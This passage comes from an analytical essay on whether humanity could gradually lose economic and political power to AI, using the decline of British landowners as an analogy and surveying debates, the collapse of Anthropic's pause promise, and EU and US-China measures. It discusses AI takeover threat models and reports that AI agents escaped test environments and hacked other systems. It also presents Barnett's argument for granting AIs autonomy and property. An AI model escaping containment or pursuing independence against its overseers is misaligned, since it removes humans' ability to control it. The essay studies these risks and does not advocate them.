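A round has no fixed length, but Millidge expects rounds to get shorter as growth speeds up. If one round is the time the economy takes to double, seven rounds take about 160 years at 3% annual growth and less than 20 years at 30%.

The decline of British landowners was within this range. Their share of millionaires fell from 95% to 7% over about 86 years, a relative decline of about 3% a year. This is only a rough guide, because it measures landowners' share of the very rich rather than of all wealth.

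People whose share of the economy is shrinking can still get richer in absolute terms. Suppose the old owners start with the whole economy, which doubles in every round, and lose 10% of their share each time. After seven rounds they own slightly less than half of an economy 128 times as large, so they are about 61 times as rich.

The calculation assumes that someone else keeps what the old owners lose. Landowners lost their share to industrialists, who could own factories and leave them to their children. Humanity can lose its share only if AIs can own or control the wealth that people lose. If wealth only moves from one person to another, humanity still has 100% of it, however quickly individual fortunes rise and fall.

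Trammell and Patel think AI could slow the rise and fall of fortunes. New fortunes have often replaced old ones because entrepreneurs keep part of what they create. An AI entrepreneur would itself be capital, so its gains would go to whoever owned it. Unless governments redistributed wealth, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when automation arrived, or to their heirs.

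Millidge accepts that his argument depends on AIs acting for themselves, and he sees little direct economic reason to build such AIs. He expects them to appear anyway, through mistakes, malice, or people gradually letting AIs do more without supervision. He advises preventing AIs from copying themselves, trading, or supporting themselves financially independently of people.

### Davidson's reply that AIs are property

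In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that people would keep the income from AI by default, because AIs are property and their earnings go to their human owners. He sees no reason why competition would change this, since owners can compete by telling an AI to make them as much money as possible without checking in with them. AIs could also invest people's savings for them, which would help with finding the right new businesses.

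He thinks people could stay richer than AIs even if AIs earned wages. Because more AIs can be made quickly, competition among them might push their wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

A tax like this would change the leakage calculation. Suppose that in each round people lose a fraction l of their share but taxes return to them a fraction r of the AIs' share. People's share stops falling when the two flows are equal, which happens when it reaches

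r / (l + r)

If people lose 10% of their share of the economy each period and taxes return 5% of AI's share to them, they end up with a third of the economy instead of almost nothing. If taxes return 10%, they end up with half. But this works only as long as the government collects the tax and passes it on.

Davidson's readers questioned both parts of this argument. One objected that his reasoning about wages would also prove that companies can never grow, because competition should make their costs equal to their revenue. In practice, some companies make a profit and use it to gain a lasting advantage, and some AIs might do the same. AIs could also be hard to tax if they organised themselves as companies and claimed what they bought for themselves as business expenses.

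Governments would have to choose carefully what to tax. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI eventually does every essential task, and finds that nearly all income then goes to the owners of capital. A tax on AI services would eventually raise little, because those services would make up a shrinking part of output. A tax on capital would still reduce inequality. If the government used the revenue to pay everyone a basic income, incomes would be as equal as if it had handed out some of the capital. But the same owners would still hold the capital, and everyone else would depend on the government to keep paying them.

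To reduce this dependence, Davidson suggests that the government use taxes on AI to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the return. People would then have an income without fresh redistribution every year, much as Irish landlords who took cash did not have to trust the government to keep paying them. The rule against spending the capital would work a bit like an entail, so people would need to be free to move their money between investments, a freedom many landowners lacked.

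Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that property and taxes both depend on the state, and that this dependence would matter more once people had no wages. A worker who loses his savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing to live on.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI services, compares a government funded by AI revenue with those of oil-rich countries. Neither kind of government depends much on its citizens' work. The paper names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where the government shares enough oil money to keep most citizens fairly comfortable. The two Gulf monarchies are still useful examples, because their citizens receive a good deal from the state but have little power over it.

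*Position* recommends introducing the tax before governments lose their reason to do so. If *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* is right, governments would later have to replace it with a tax on capital. That would be harder, because investors can easily move capital to countries with lower taxes.

Davidson thinks AI could concentrate wealth and power in the hands of a few people. He considers either this or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI about ten times as likely as a future in which alignment works but every human loses power. If he is right, most people are less like the landowners than like the farm labourers who lost work when cheap grain arrived, except that the labourers could move to towns where employers needed them.

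### Would aligned AI managers obey their owners?

Good alignment would help narrow the gap between owners' and managers' interests, since an aligned AI would run a business as its owner wanted. Landowners never had managers like that. It would be as if a family that owned 1% of Britain's capital in 1800 also had 1% of its manufacturers and workers, all devoted to making the family richer.

If owners had such help, they might not lose any of their share. Suppose that independent AIs control 1% of the world's capital and people with equally capable, aligned AIs control the other 99%. People could then copy whatever the independent AIs do to make their 1% grow, which AI safety researchers call strategy-stealing. People would keep about 99%, and the leak in Millidge's formula would be zero.

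This argument depends on the assumption that following human wishes brings no competitive disadvantage. But owners who want to understand an important decision before approving it may lose business to owners who let their AIs decide at once. People also need food, homes and clean air, and independent AIs could save money by doing without these things. Even a 1% disadvantage each round would halve people's share in about 70 rounds.

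Kulveit raises a different objection, that an AI can be aligned with an institution without serving any particular person. If a government's AIs served the state as a whole, its officials might end up approving decisions they had no real part in making. If the AIs served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials would not foresee this and change the AIs' goals, or why AIs that served the state would not pursue its official purpose of protecting the public.

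Kulveit and Davidson also mean different things by alignment. Kulveit is willing to call an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between people's wishes reasonably well. He agrees that an AI that served humanity's deepest wishes would prevent the problem, but that is a much higher standard. Davidson thinks ordinary alignment would be enough to make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than AIs that seek power.

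Kulveit adds that money does not protect people from bad ideas. Anonymous social media accounts, often run by people with very little money, already influence what some of the world's richest people think. So an AI could faithfully follow its owner's wishes while other AIs changed what the owner wished for.

### Would AIs respect human property?

Davidson's argument also requires people's legal ownership to remain secure. In the 80,000 Hours interview, David Duvenaud imagines a small group of "legacy humans" who own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times as large as today's. They would not produce or decide anything, and he doubts their property would stay safe. He compares them to a "useless head of state", though he calls this one of the fuzzier parts of his account.

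The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Dos Capital*, is more dismissive. He compares asserting property rights against superintelligent AI to waving a card marked "I OWN YOU" at the sea.

A comment on *on owning galaxies*, an essay about who will own the far future, gives a reason to be more hopeful. Companies already write documents that set out how their AIs should behave, including obeying the law. If superintelligent AIs followed such a document, the new economy could grow out of the old one with money and property intact. A second commenter replied that new elites have often used technological change to overthrow old ones, as when industrial capitalists defeated the aristocracy. The first answered that the people in charge of AI would themselves be rich and would want to keep a system that had served them well.

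In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes letting AIs own property too. He points out that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take everything in Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. He thinks the main reason they don't is that people everywhere would wonder who was next and stop investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason not to take people's property, even if people had no useful work to offer and couldn't defend themselves.

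Assadi accepts that this would fail if one AI became far more powerful than everyone else, if AIs coordinated so well that they no longer needed property law, or if they agreed to protect property only for one another. His clearest historical case of total expropriation that may have benefited those who did it is Tasmania, where British settlers had far better technology than the native people and no shared legal system with them. He expects AIs to develop gradually inside human companies, which would make a sharp split between humans and AIs less likely.

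The land reforms in South Korea and Taiwan are evidence against his argument. Both governments took farmland from landlords, and both countries then industrialised quickly, so manufacturers evidently did not conclude that their factories would be next. A government can take one group's property without frightening other owners if the line between the groups is easy to see, as it would be between people and AIs.

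Giving AIs property rights would also make Millidge's leak possible, because they could then keep what they earned. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein recommend similar rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that peaceful trade would benefit both people and AIs more than conflict. Such rights might reduce the risk of a violent takeover, but they could also increase the risk that people gradually lose economic power.

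### Did kings give up power peacefully?

Kulveit thinks people could keep receiving income in name without any say over it. His example is the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. At that time, the king had a lot of influence over these taxes and could spend the money. The office still collects in the king's name, but he no longer controls the taxes or the revenue.

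A reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament, lost a civil war and was beheaded in 1649. His son regained the throne but had to accept more limits on his power. James II was overthrown in 1688, and his successor gave up more power. French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI in 1793. British kings surrendered most of their remaining power at Parliament's request, but by then they knew that a king who refused could be overthrown or killed.

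If AIs followed this pattern, they would violently take over a few countries, and the others would then surrender without a fight. This is much closer to the older accounts of AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

The objection also applies to many landowners, who gave way to revolutionaries, occupying armies or a government's threats. But force explains when they surrendered better than why they had become too weak to resist. By 1911, cheap grain, growing towns and new industrial fortunes had been weakening British landowners for decades, without any violence against them.

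A gradual loss of power and a sudden one can therefore be stages of the same process. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future with AI is similar, with some gradual disempowerment before alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens.

The history of kings and landowners is weaker evidence that people could lose power even if every AI stayed obedient. The people who threatened landowners had their own aims and could riot, fight them or outvote them. Obedient AIs would threaten people only if other people told them to. The more coercion caused the landowners' fall, the more the AI comparison depends on someone using AI as a weapon or on AIs ceasing to obey.

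The same reader suggested that persuasion also helped weaken kings. Most of the best writers were commoners, and their arguments for sharing power convinced some aristocrats. AIs might persuade people in a similar way. But Louis XVI's court tolerated Voltaire's hostile wit partly because nobody equally funny was flattering it, whereas AIs could write brilliantly for any side. Groups that wanted humans to stay in charge might pay for only 1% of AI-written material and still produce work that people enjoyed as much as the rest.

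### Where humans and landowners differ

The table compares the landowners' position with humanity's. The last column shows how each difference affects humanity's safety relative to the landowners'.

| | Landed elite | Humanity | Effect on humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | A few thousand families in Britain, among millions of other people | Over 8 billion people, but AIs could multiply much faster | Safer at first |
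| The vote | Began with most political power, then shared it with people who demanded it | People have every vote and AIs have none | Safer |
| Joining the new elite | Could buy shares, lease out coal or marry into business families | Some people can own AI companies, but nobody can yet become an AI | More exposed, especially people with few savings |
| Dependence on the rising group | Needed manufacturers little at first, while manufacturers needed land | Would rely on AIs for work, defence and advice, while AIs needed people less and less | More exposed |
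| Outside allies | Sometimes had industrialists, monarchs or foreign governments on their side | None, unless some AIs take people's side | More exposed |
| Needs of the rising group | Food, homes and safety, like the landowners | Electricity, computer chips and space | More exposed |
| Origin of the rising group | Independent people with aims of their own | People design and train AIs | Safer, if alignment works |

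Humanity's greatest advantage over the landed elites is that people can try to choose the goals of the AIs they make. No landowner could design a manufacturer who would put the landowner's interests first. If alignment works well enough, AIs could be on humanity's side from the start.

Voting is another advantage humans have over the landed elites. Landowners could keep their formal power only by excluding other people, who protested and eventually outnumbered them at elections, whereas humans can deny AIs the vote without excluding one another. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes legal entities run by AIs, relies on this advantage in its reply to fears of gradual disempowerment. Voters could ban these entities from critical industries, let them grow only as they proved trustworthy, or tax them and share out the money. Duvenaud is less optimistic, and expects politicians to promise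 human oversight and then find that competition leaves them no workable way to provide it.

Large numbers help people win elections and organise protests, but they also make collective action harder, as Olson argued.

Humanity's most serious disadvantage is that people might have no work to fall back on. Landowners' younger sons became clergymen, and many samurai became officials and teachers. Even a ruined landowner lived in an economy that produced food, clothes and houses, because the people who had overtaken him needed them too. In an economy that served mainly AIs, farmland might have more profitable uses than growing food. People without wages or savings would then depend on support from the government or from whoever owned the AIs.

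Owning land might not help much for a long time. According to Trammell and Patel, land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income. They expect this share to rise towards 100% if robot factories and solar panels ever fill the planet. Anyone who still owned land then would be extremely rich, but AIs or other people would have more reason to take it.

Trammell and Patel think people could keep some power without being useful, because power can come from the ability to cause destruction as well as from being needed for production. The labourers who burned haystacks in 1830 had some of this destructive power, and people without jobs could have it too. Duvenaud fears that this power would make governments less willing to tolerate protest. If 30% or 40% of people had no work and could block roads all day, he thinks a government would have to restrict their freedom or collapse,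 and it would no longer need them to be free to go to work.

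## Could governments and companies coordinate to limit the shift to AI?

A country that limits what AI systems may own or do could fall behind countries that don't, and a company that holds back on AI could lose customers to rivals. Leaders might therefore race one another even if they would all prefer a slower shift to AI.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B are two states or two companies, and each must choose between restraining its use of AI and racing ahead. The numbers in the table are invented, and higher numbers are better.

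| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by racing, and the same is true of B. If they choose only once, both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Olson's large groups have a similar problem, but two players can solve it in ways that a large group can't.

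### What would make restraint last?

If A and B face this choice many times, each can threaten to race forever if the other breaks an agreement. Let β again be the weight a player gives the next period relative to this one, and suppose it is 0.8. Keeping the agreement earns A 3 points each period, which is worth 3 / (1 − 0.8), or 15 points in total. Cheating earns A 4 points once and then 1 point in every later period, which is worth 8 in total, so A keeps the agreement.

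The threat works only if B finds out. If B takes k periods to notice, A gets 4 points in each of them, and A keeps the agreement only if

β^k > (4 − 3) / (4 − 1)

The numerator is A's gain from each period of undetected cheating, and the denominator is A's loss in each period after B responds. When β is 0.8, A keeps the agreement if B would notice cheating within four periods, but cheats if B would take five.

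Agreements are also easier to keep with few players. If each player has a 95% chance of keeping the agreement, independently of the others, two players will both keep it 90% of the time, but twenty will all keep it only 36% of the time.

So far, we have assumed that a cheater's advantage ends as soon as the other side responds. But AI can help to build better AI, so a short head start might become permanent. Let p be the chance that one period of cheating gives A a lasting lead, worth 4 points in every later period. Cheating is then worth 8 + 12p, which is more than the 15 from cooperating once p is above about 58%. If p is above two-thirds, even a very patient player will cheat, because patience also makes a permanent lead more valuable.

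### Davidson's case that leaders could coordinate

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would all lose power against their will. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, and governments can regulate the companies. He thinks these leaders would very probably face the same choice repeatedly, which makes stable cooperation possible.

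He also expects them to have good advice. If people have learned to align AI, a leader could ask a truthful and very capable assistant where current policy was heading. The assistant might explain that the winner of the race would have no real control over its own AIs. This would change the payoffs. Suppose A now thinks racing against a restrained B is worth only 2 points instead of 4. A no longer wants to cheat, and will restrain itself as long as it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

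Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. People may not see a coup or a sudden AI takeover coming until it is too late, but they could see a slow loss of influence as it happened and use AI to help correct it. He therefore thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

His argument concerns only the leaders. As a worst case, he imagines them waiting in a bunker while their AIs compete, then coming out to control whatever the AIs have won. A few dozen people could coordinate well enough to protect their own position and still leave everyone else without power.

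### Why leaders might fail to agree

Davidson also sets out the opposite case, which he finds more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies spread across America, China, Europe and the Middle East, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. Hundreds of executives, owners and officials would then have to agree to stop the race. Some would refuse even a good deal because they considered the other side wicked, as people do in long wars.

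In this scenario, truthful advice doesn't help much because few people want it. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies sell those. Executives don't want to admit this even to themselves, and may end up without a truthful AI to use. Davidson doubts that this would happen, since employees would have strong reasons to want an honest model and a company could always keep one for internal use.

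Kulveit, replying to him, rejects the idea that dozens of people control a large state or company. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than he controls it. A chief executive who slowed the shift to AI might lose his job to someone who wouldn't, and a president might face generals who feared a rival's progress. A state that tried to opt out of AI could be as vulnerable as Russia was in the Crimean War.

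Waiting for clear evidence of danger also makes restraint harder, because firms and armies come to depend on AI in the meantime. If this dependence reduces the value of joint restraint in the example from 3 points to 1.5, keeping the agreement is worth 7.5 in total and cheating is still worth 8. The players would then break an agreement that would have lasted if they had made it early. Davidson's advice to respond later is sound only if people notice the danger faster than they become dependent.

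### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to restrain itself without waiting for an agreement. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause development if the safeguards weren't ready in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

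Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the outcome in the table where A restrains and B races. The company also says that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the commitment in anticipation of a race it expected to lose if it paused.

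Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has promised to follow some of the stricter recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too. A conditional promise is a sensible strategy in a repeated game, but it depends on each company being able to check what its rivals do. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

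Anthropic's old policy had some effect while restraint required little sacrifice. In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the EU later began to require such frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic also introduced stronger protections against the misuse of its models to make weapons, a burden it considered reasonable.

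The next levels looked much harder to reach alone. One would have required protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND calls "currently not possible". It was also unclear when a model had crossed a threshold. Claude models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before they ended. Companies that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold will also find it hard to tell whether a rival has broken an agreement based on that threshold.

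People disagree about how firm the promise had been. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the promise was binding. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think the company broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless.

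The episode is good evidence that a company's promise is weak when the company can rewrite it, but it reveals little about whether AI companies could keep a joint agreement, because they never had one. Nobody found out whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have matched a pause. A company that simply wanted to race would also have blamed its competitors. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. If they mean it, they should accept a rule that binds every company.

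### The statement against Anthropic

Critics later tried to hold Anthropic to account for the decision. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #86* (November 2026), reports over 1,000 signatures within a week.

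This was a way of punishing a company for not restraining itself, and it came at a sensitive time, just before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. But signing a statement requires very little of the signers, and even people who could hardly agree on how much to slow AI down can all sign one. It is also too early to tell whether the statement affected investors or changed the company's behaviour.

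Such criticism could even backfire by convincing other companies that it is safer to promise little. Anthropic was open to the charge of breaking a promise because it had made an unusually strong one.

### What the European Commission can do

A government can make racing less profitable. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

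For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. A company might accept the fine if it expected a lasting lead to be worth far more. Losing access to European customers would be a stronger threat, at least for a company that sells much of its output in Europe.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers think the law doesn't cover such tests because of an exemption for research.

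The planned investigations are evidence that regulators of a large market can demand answers from companies based elsewhere. But the investigations began with the companies' own disclosures, so they are little evidence of whether the Commission would have found the problem by itself. The Commission also has not yet shown that it is willing to use its strongest powers. Using them would deprive European firms of tools that their foreign competitors could still buy.

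### What the United States and China have agreed

European rules cannot stop a race between America and China. The two countries' leaders agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

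The talks made more progress in 2026. In May, the two governments agreed to hold a new dialogue, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. He kept export controls on AI chips out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

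Within a week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for such alerts. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts hoped the channel and other new working groups would stop disputes from escalating. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. By November the plans also included sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

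Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement, but quotes Xi as saying he wants AI to remain under human control.

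An agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions could matter a lot in the long run, because it might keep governments dependent on human soldiers. But an officer could count as "involved" whether he makes a decision himself or approves an AI's plan in a few seconds. Neither government has explained how the other could check its compliance, and an army that believed AI made decisions faster would be tempted to cheat in a war.

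The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead, and that China was probably "many years behind" in chips. In the simple game, A and B start out equal, but a country that expects to win has less reason to accept limits. Its rival may think an agreement to stop where they are would keep it behind.

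The talks have shown that two hostile governments can agree on steps that require little sacrifice from either, but not that either would give up an advantage. Neither the agreements nor the European investigations nor Anthropic's old promise limits how much work people hand over to AI. These measures deal with accidents, weapons and military decisions, so gradual disempowerment could continue even if everybody complied with them.

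### How much time is there?

British landowners lost the House of Lords' veto about ninety years after industry overtook farming. After each extension of the vote, they had time to see how new voters behaved before the next one. By contrast, Japan's daimyo lost their domains three years after the Meiji Restoration.

Some forecasters think people have very little time to limit the shift to AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The group's forecasters see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. They make an exception for a substantial deliberate slowdown, so they think the date could still change. Another group, Sentinel, has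 moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Nextgov/FCW, November 2026).

Other evidence points to a slower pace. The research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported a combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Many of those researchers would probably choose an earlier date now because AI has advanced so much since then.

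These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. People could lose power more slowly than AI improves, because firms have to reorganise, builders have to put up data centres and factories, and lawmakers can require human approval. If the economic shift took another 20 years, people would have longer than in the most alarming forecasts, but still less than a quarter of the time British landowners had.

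Diplomacy is slow by comparison. The United States and China took 34 months to get from agreeing to talk about AI to agreeing to set up an alert channel. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will take over AI research in less time than that, so limits negotiated at the same pace would come too late. But most of the progress came between May and November 2026, which suggests that governments can move faster when their leaders want an agreement.

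Faster progress also makes cheating harder to detect in time. In an example from Anthropic's policy, the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold if the pace doubles. At the normal pace, a project that stayed hidden for six months would get three times ahead of a rival that stood still. At double the pace, it would get nine times ahead. Inspections twice a year might be enough at the normal pace but useless at the faster one.

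### Could AI help people reach and keep agreements?

AI is speeding up the race, and some researchers hope it can speed up cooperation too. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a list of research projects, Raymond Douglas suggests using AI to mediate disputes, bargain on people's behalf and let them prove something about themselves without revealing everything.

Suppose one government would accept limits on AI if it could inspect at least 60% of its rival's data centres, and the rival would open up to 70%. An agreement is possible, but neither wants to reveal its figure first. Both could give their figures in confidence to an AI mediator, which would announce only that a deal existed and propose 65%. AI delegates could also search thousands of possible packages for one that both sides preferred to racing, far faster than human diplomats could.

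Checking that both sides keep an agreement is harder. Davidson describes a problem that could stop one country's AI from verifying another's. To be sure that nobody had hidden anything, the inspecting AI would need to see all the training data and code. The other country would fear that the inspecting AI was a spy, and could rule this out only by seeing all of that AI's own training data and code.

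Two countries might avoid this by jointly building a simple inspection system, checking every part of it, and limiting its output to yes or no. They would still have to trust the computers it ran on, and a system simple enough for both to understand might miss what a much more capable AI was hiding.

Counting chips and data centres is less ambitious and doesn't require understanding the AI that runs on them. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But governments can know where the chips are without knowing who is using them. The recent American restrictions also cover data centres outside China, because Chinese organisations can rent computing power there. An agreement among developers also would not bind people who already have copies of models that anyone can download.

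An agreement also needs a way to punish cheating. Davidson suggests that the strongest commitments might require countries to hand full military power to AIs that would enforce the terms, and that people would be reluctant to do so. Their reluctance would be reasonable, because such a treaty might end the race but would also give AIs the control of force that people were trying to keep.

Douglas thinks perfect bargaining through AI delegates would greatly reduce many of the dangers, though not all. Organisations seek influence even without competitors, and a product can harm people who choose it freely, as some drugs do. Even a world government strong enough to stop every race would still have officials who flatter their superiors, build alliances and buy votes, and AIs could help them.

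## Would people choose to resist the shift?

Any lasting limit on the shift to AI would need support from people who may be benefiting from it. They would have to accept slower growth or more expensive services to keep more power. Matthew Barnett argues that they might reasonably refuse.

### Barnett's case for accepting a smaller share

In a comment on Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Barnett agreed that people would probably lose power to AI, even under strict regulation, but did not think this had to be bad. He wrote that eighteenth-century aristocrats could have tried to stop the Industrial Revolution and might have stayed dominant for several more decades. But they were individuals with no single interest in keeping everyone else out of power. Many gained from industry, and some became industrialists. He thinks they eventually came to care more about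 other people's well-being than about the dominance of their class.

Most of the new wealth did not come at the aristocrats' expense, so a landowner could get richer while his share of the total fell. Most people outside his class became better off too. Barnett thinks AI could have similar effects. People would make fewer of the world's decisions and own a smaller share of its wealth, but they could still live better than now.

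In a longer essay, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he limits this claim to peaceful disempowerment. He would not call it peaceful if AIs stole people's wealth and left them poor, took away all their rights, or heated the atmosphere until nobody could survive.

He also argues that an AI with a sophisticated enough mind would deserve freedom for the same reasons a person does. Parents let their children grow up, pursue their own goals and sometimes become powerful. Barnett sees no moral reason to treat such an AI differently just because it isn't biological. He imagines genetically engineered people who exist only to serve their parents, with protection from abuse but no right to aims of their own. He suspects most people would find this horrifying, yet many researchers want to treat AIs in much the same way. He accepts that caution makes sense for now, because nobody has much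 experience of how advanced AIs behave.

Davidson also thinks giving up some control could be good, but for a different reason. He argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. The AIs he has in mind would still serve people, whereas Barnett is willing to share the future with AIs that have other goals.

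### Who gained when landowners lost?

The history supports some of Barnett's argument. Many British landowners had investments outside farming, and elites that resisted change sometimes kept power for several more decades. Resistance could also greatly harm other people. Southern planters kept their power partly by denying black Southerners the vote.

It is much harder to show that aristocrats came to value other people's power more than their own. The House of Lords gave up its veto in 1911 under threat, and landowners founded very few of Britain's large industrial firms.

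The people who gained from the landowners' decline were other humans, so someone who cares equally about everyone can easily approve of a change that made a few thousand families less powerful and millions of people better off. If AIs replaced humanity as the dominant group, however, the gains might go to beings that feel nothing, and then no one would benefit in a way that could make up for what humans lost.

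Barnett thinks advanced AIs would probably have experiences that matter morally. He notes that consciousness seems to be common among animals, which suggests to him that it is useful and could arise in machines that behave in similar ways. He also leans towards thinking that satisfying a being's preferences matters whether or not it feels pleasure and pain. Readers who reject both ideas have little reason to accept his conclusion, even if the landowners did well after losing power.

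Landowners' descendants could also join the new elite. A duke's son could marry a railway heiress or become a company director, and his children would belong to both groups. People can profit from AI, but their families can't merge with AIs in this way. Barnett suggests that people might eventually upload their minds to computers to join the AIs. Nobody knows how to do this, or whether the upload would be the same person.

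A commenter on Barnett's essay doubted that independent AIs would get rich, because other groups caught up with aristocrats by earning wages and AIs might earn too little to save. Davidson also argued that AIs might earn too little. Barnett replied that freed slaves had gained some independence through paid work, though most started with very little. But Southern planters soon regained control over freed families' labour, so legal freedom alone might bring AIs little power.

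### Would changing one's values justify any takeover?

Duvenaud replied to Barnett's comment by asking whether he was proposing "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over". If so, Duvenaud asked, "can I have all your stuff?" He suggested that Barnett could change his values to care more about Duvenaud, and then losing everything to him wouldn't seem so bad.

People who learn to value whoever wins will approve of any outcome, including one they would now consider a disaster, so their later approval is no reason to allow it. Barnett expects his view to become more popular. Duvenaud agrees, but thinks most of those who hold it will not be human. New rulers are usually glad they took over, so people today have more reason to care whether those rulers will think human welfare matters than whether they will be glad.

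This objection is strongest against the part of Barnett's argument that relies on people changing their minds. It doesn't refute his claim that AIs may deserve freedom under values people already hold. Someone who opposes slavery because it makes a thinking being serve others does not need new values to object to enslaving a thinking machine.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud considers another argument for letting values change. If people a thousand years ago had fixed their morality permanently, we would think they had made a terrible mistake, so perhaps our descendants would think the same of us if we fixed ours. He calls this an optical illusion, because we measure moral progress by how close people came to our values, so earlier societies tend to look worse the further back we go. By the same measure, a future society with very different values would also look worse.

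The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that morality might be more like science, with facts that people gradually discover. In that case, freezing moral beliefs in the year 1000 would have preserved errors. Duvenaud replied that even if moral facts exist, AIs shaped by competition would not necessarily care about them. He expects competition to favour growth over things people value but that bring no advantage, such as family farms or particular languages.

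He thinks a good future probably involves leaving most decisions to AI, as long as people would approve of how it was running things if it asked them. He also suspects that many people who say they don't mind who controls the distant future have not thought it through. They care about their children, who will care about theirs, and replacing humanity would at some point mean replacing somebody's children.

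### What companies do when AI is cheap

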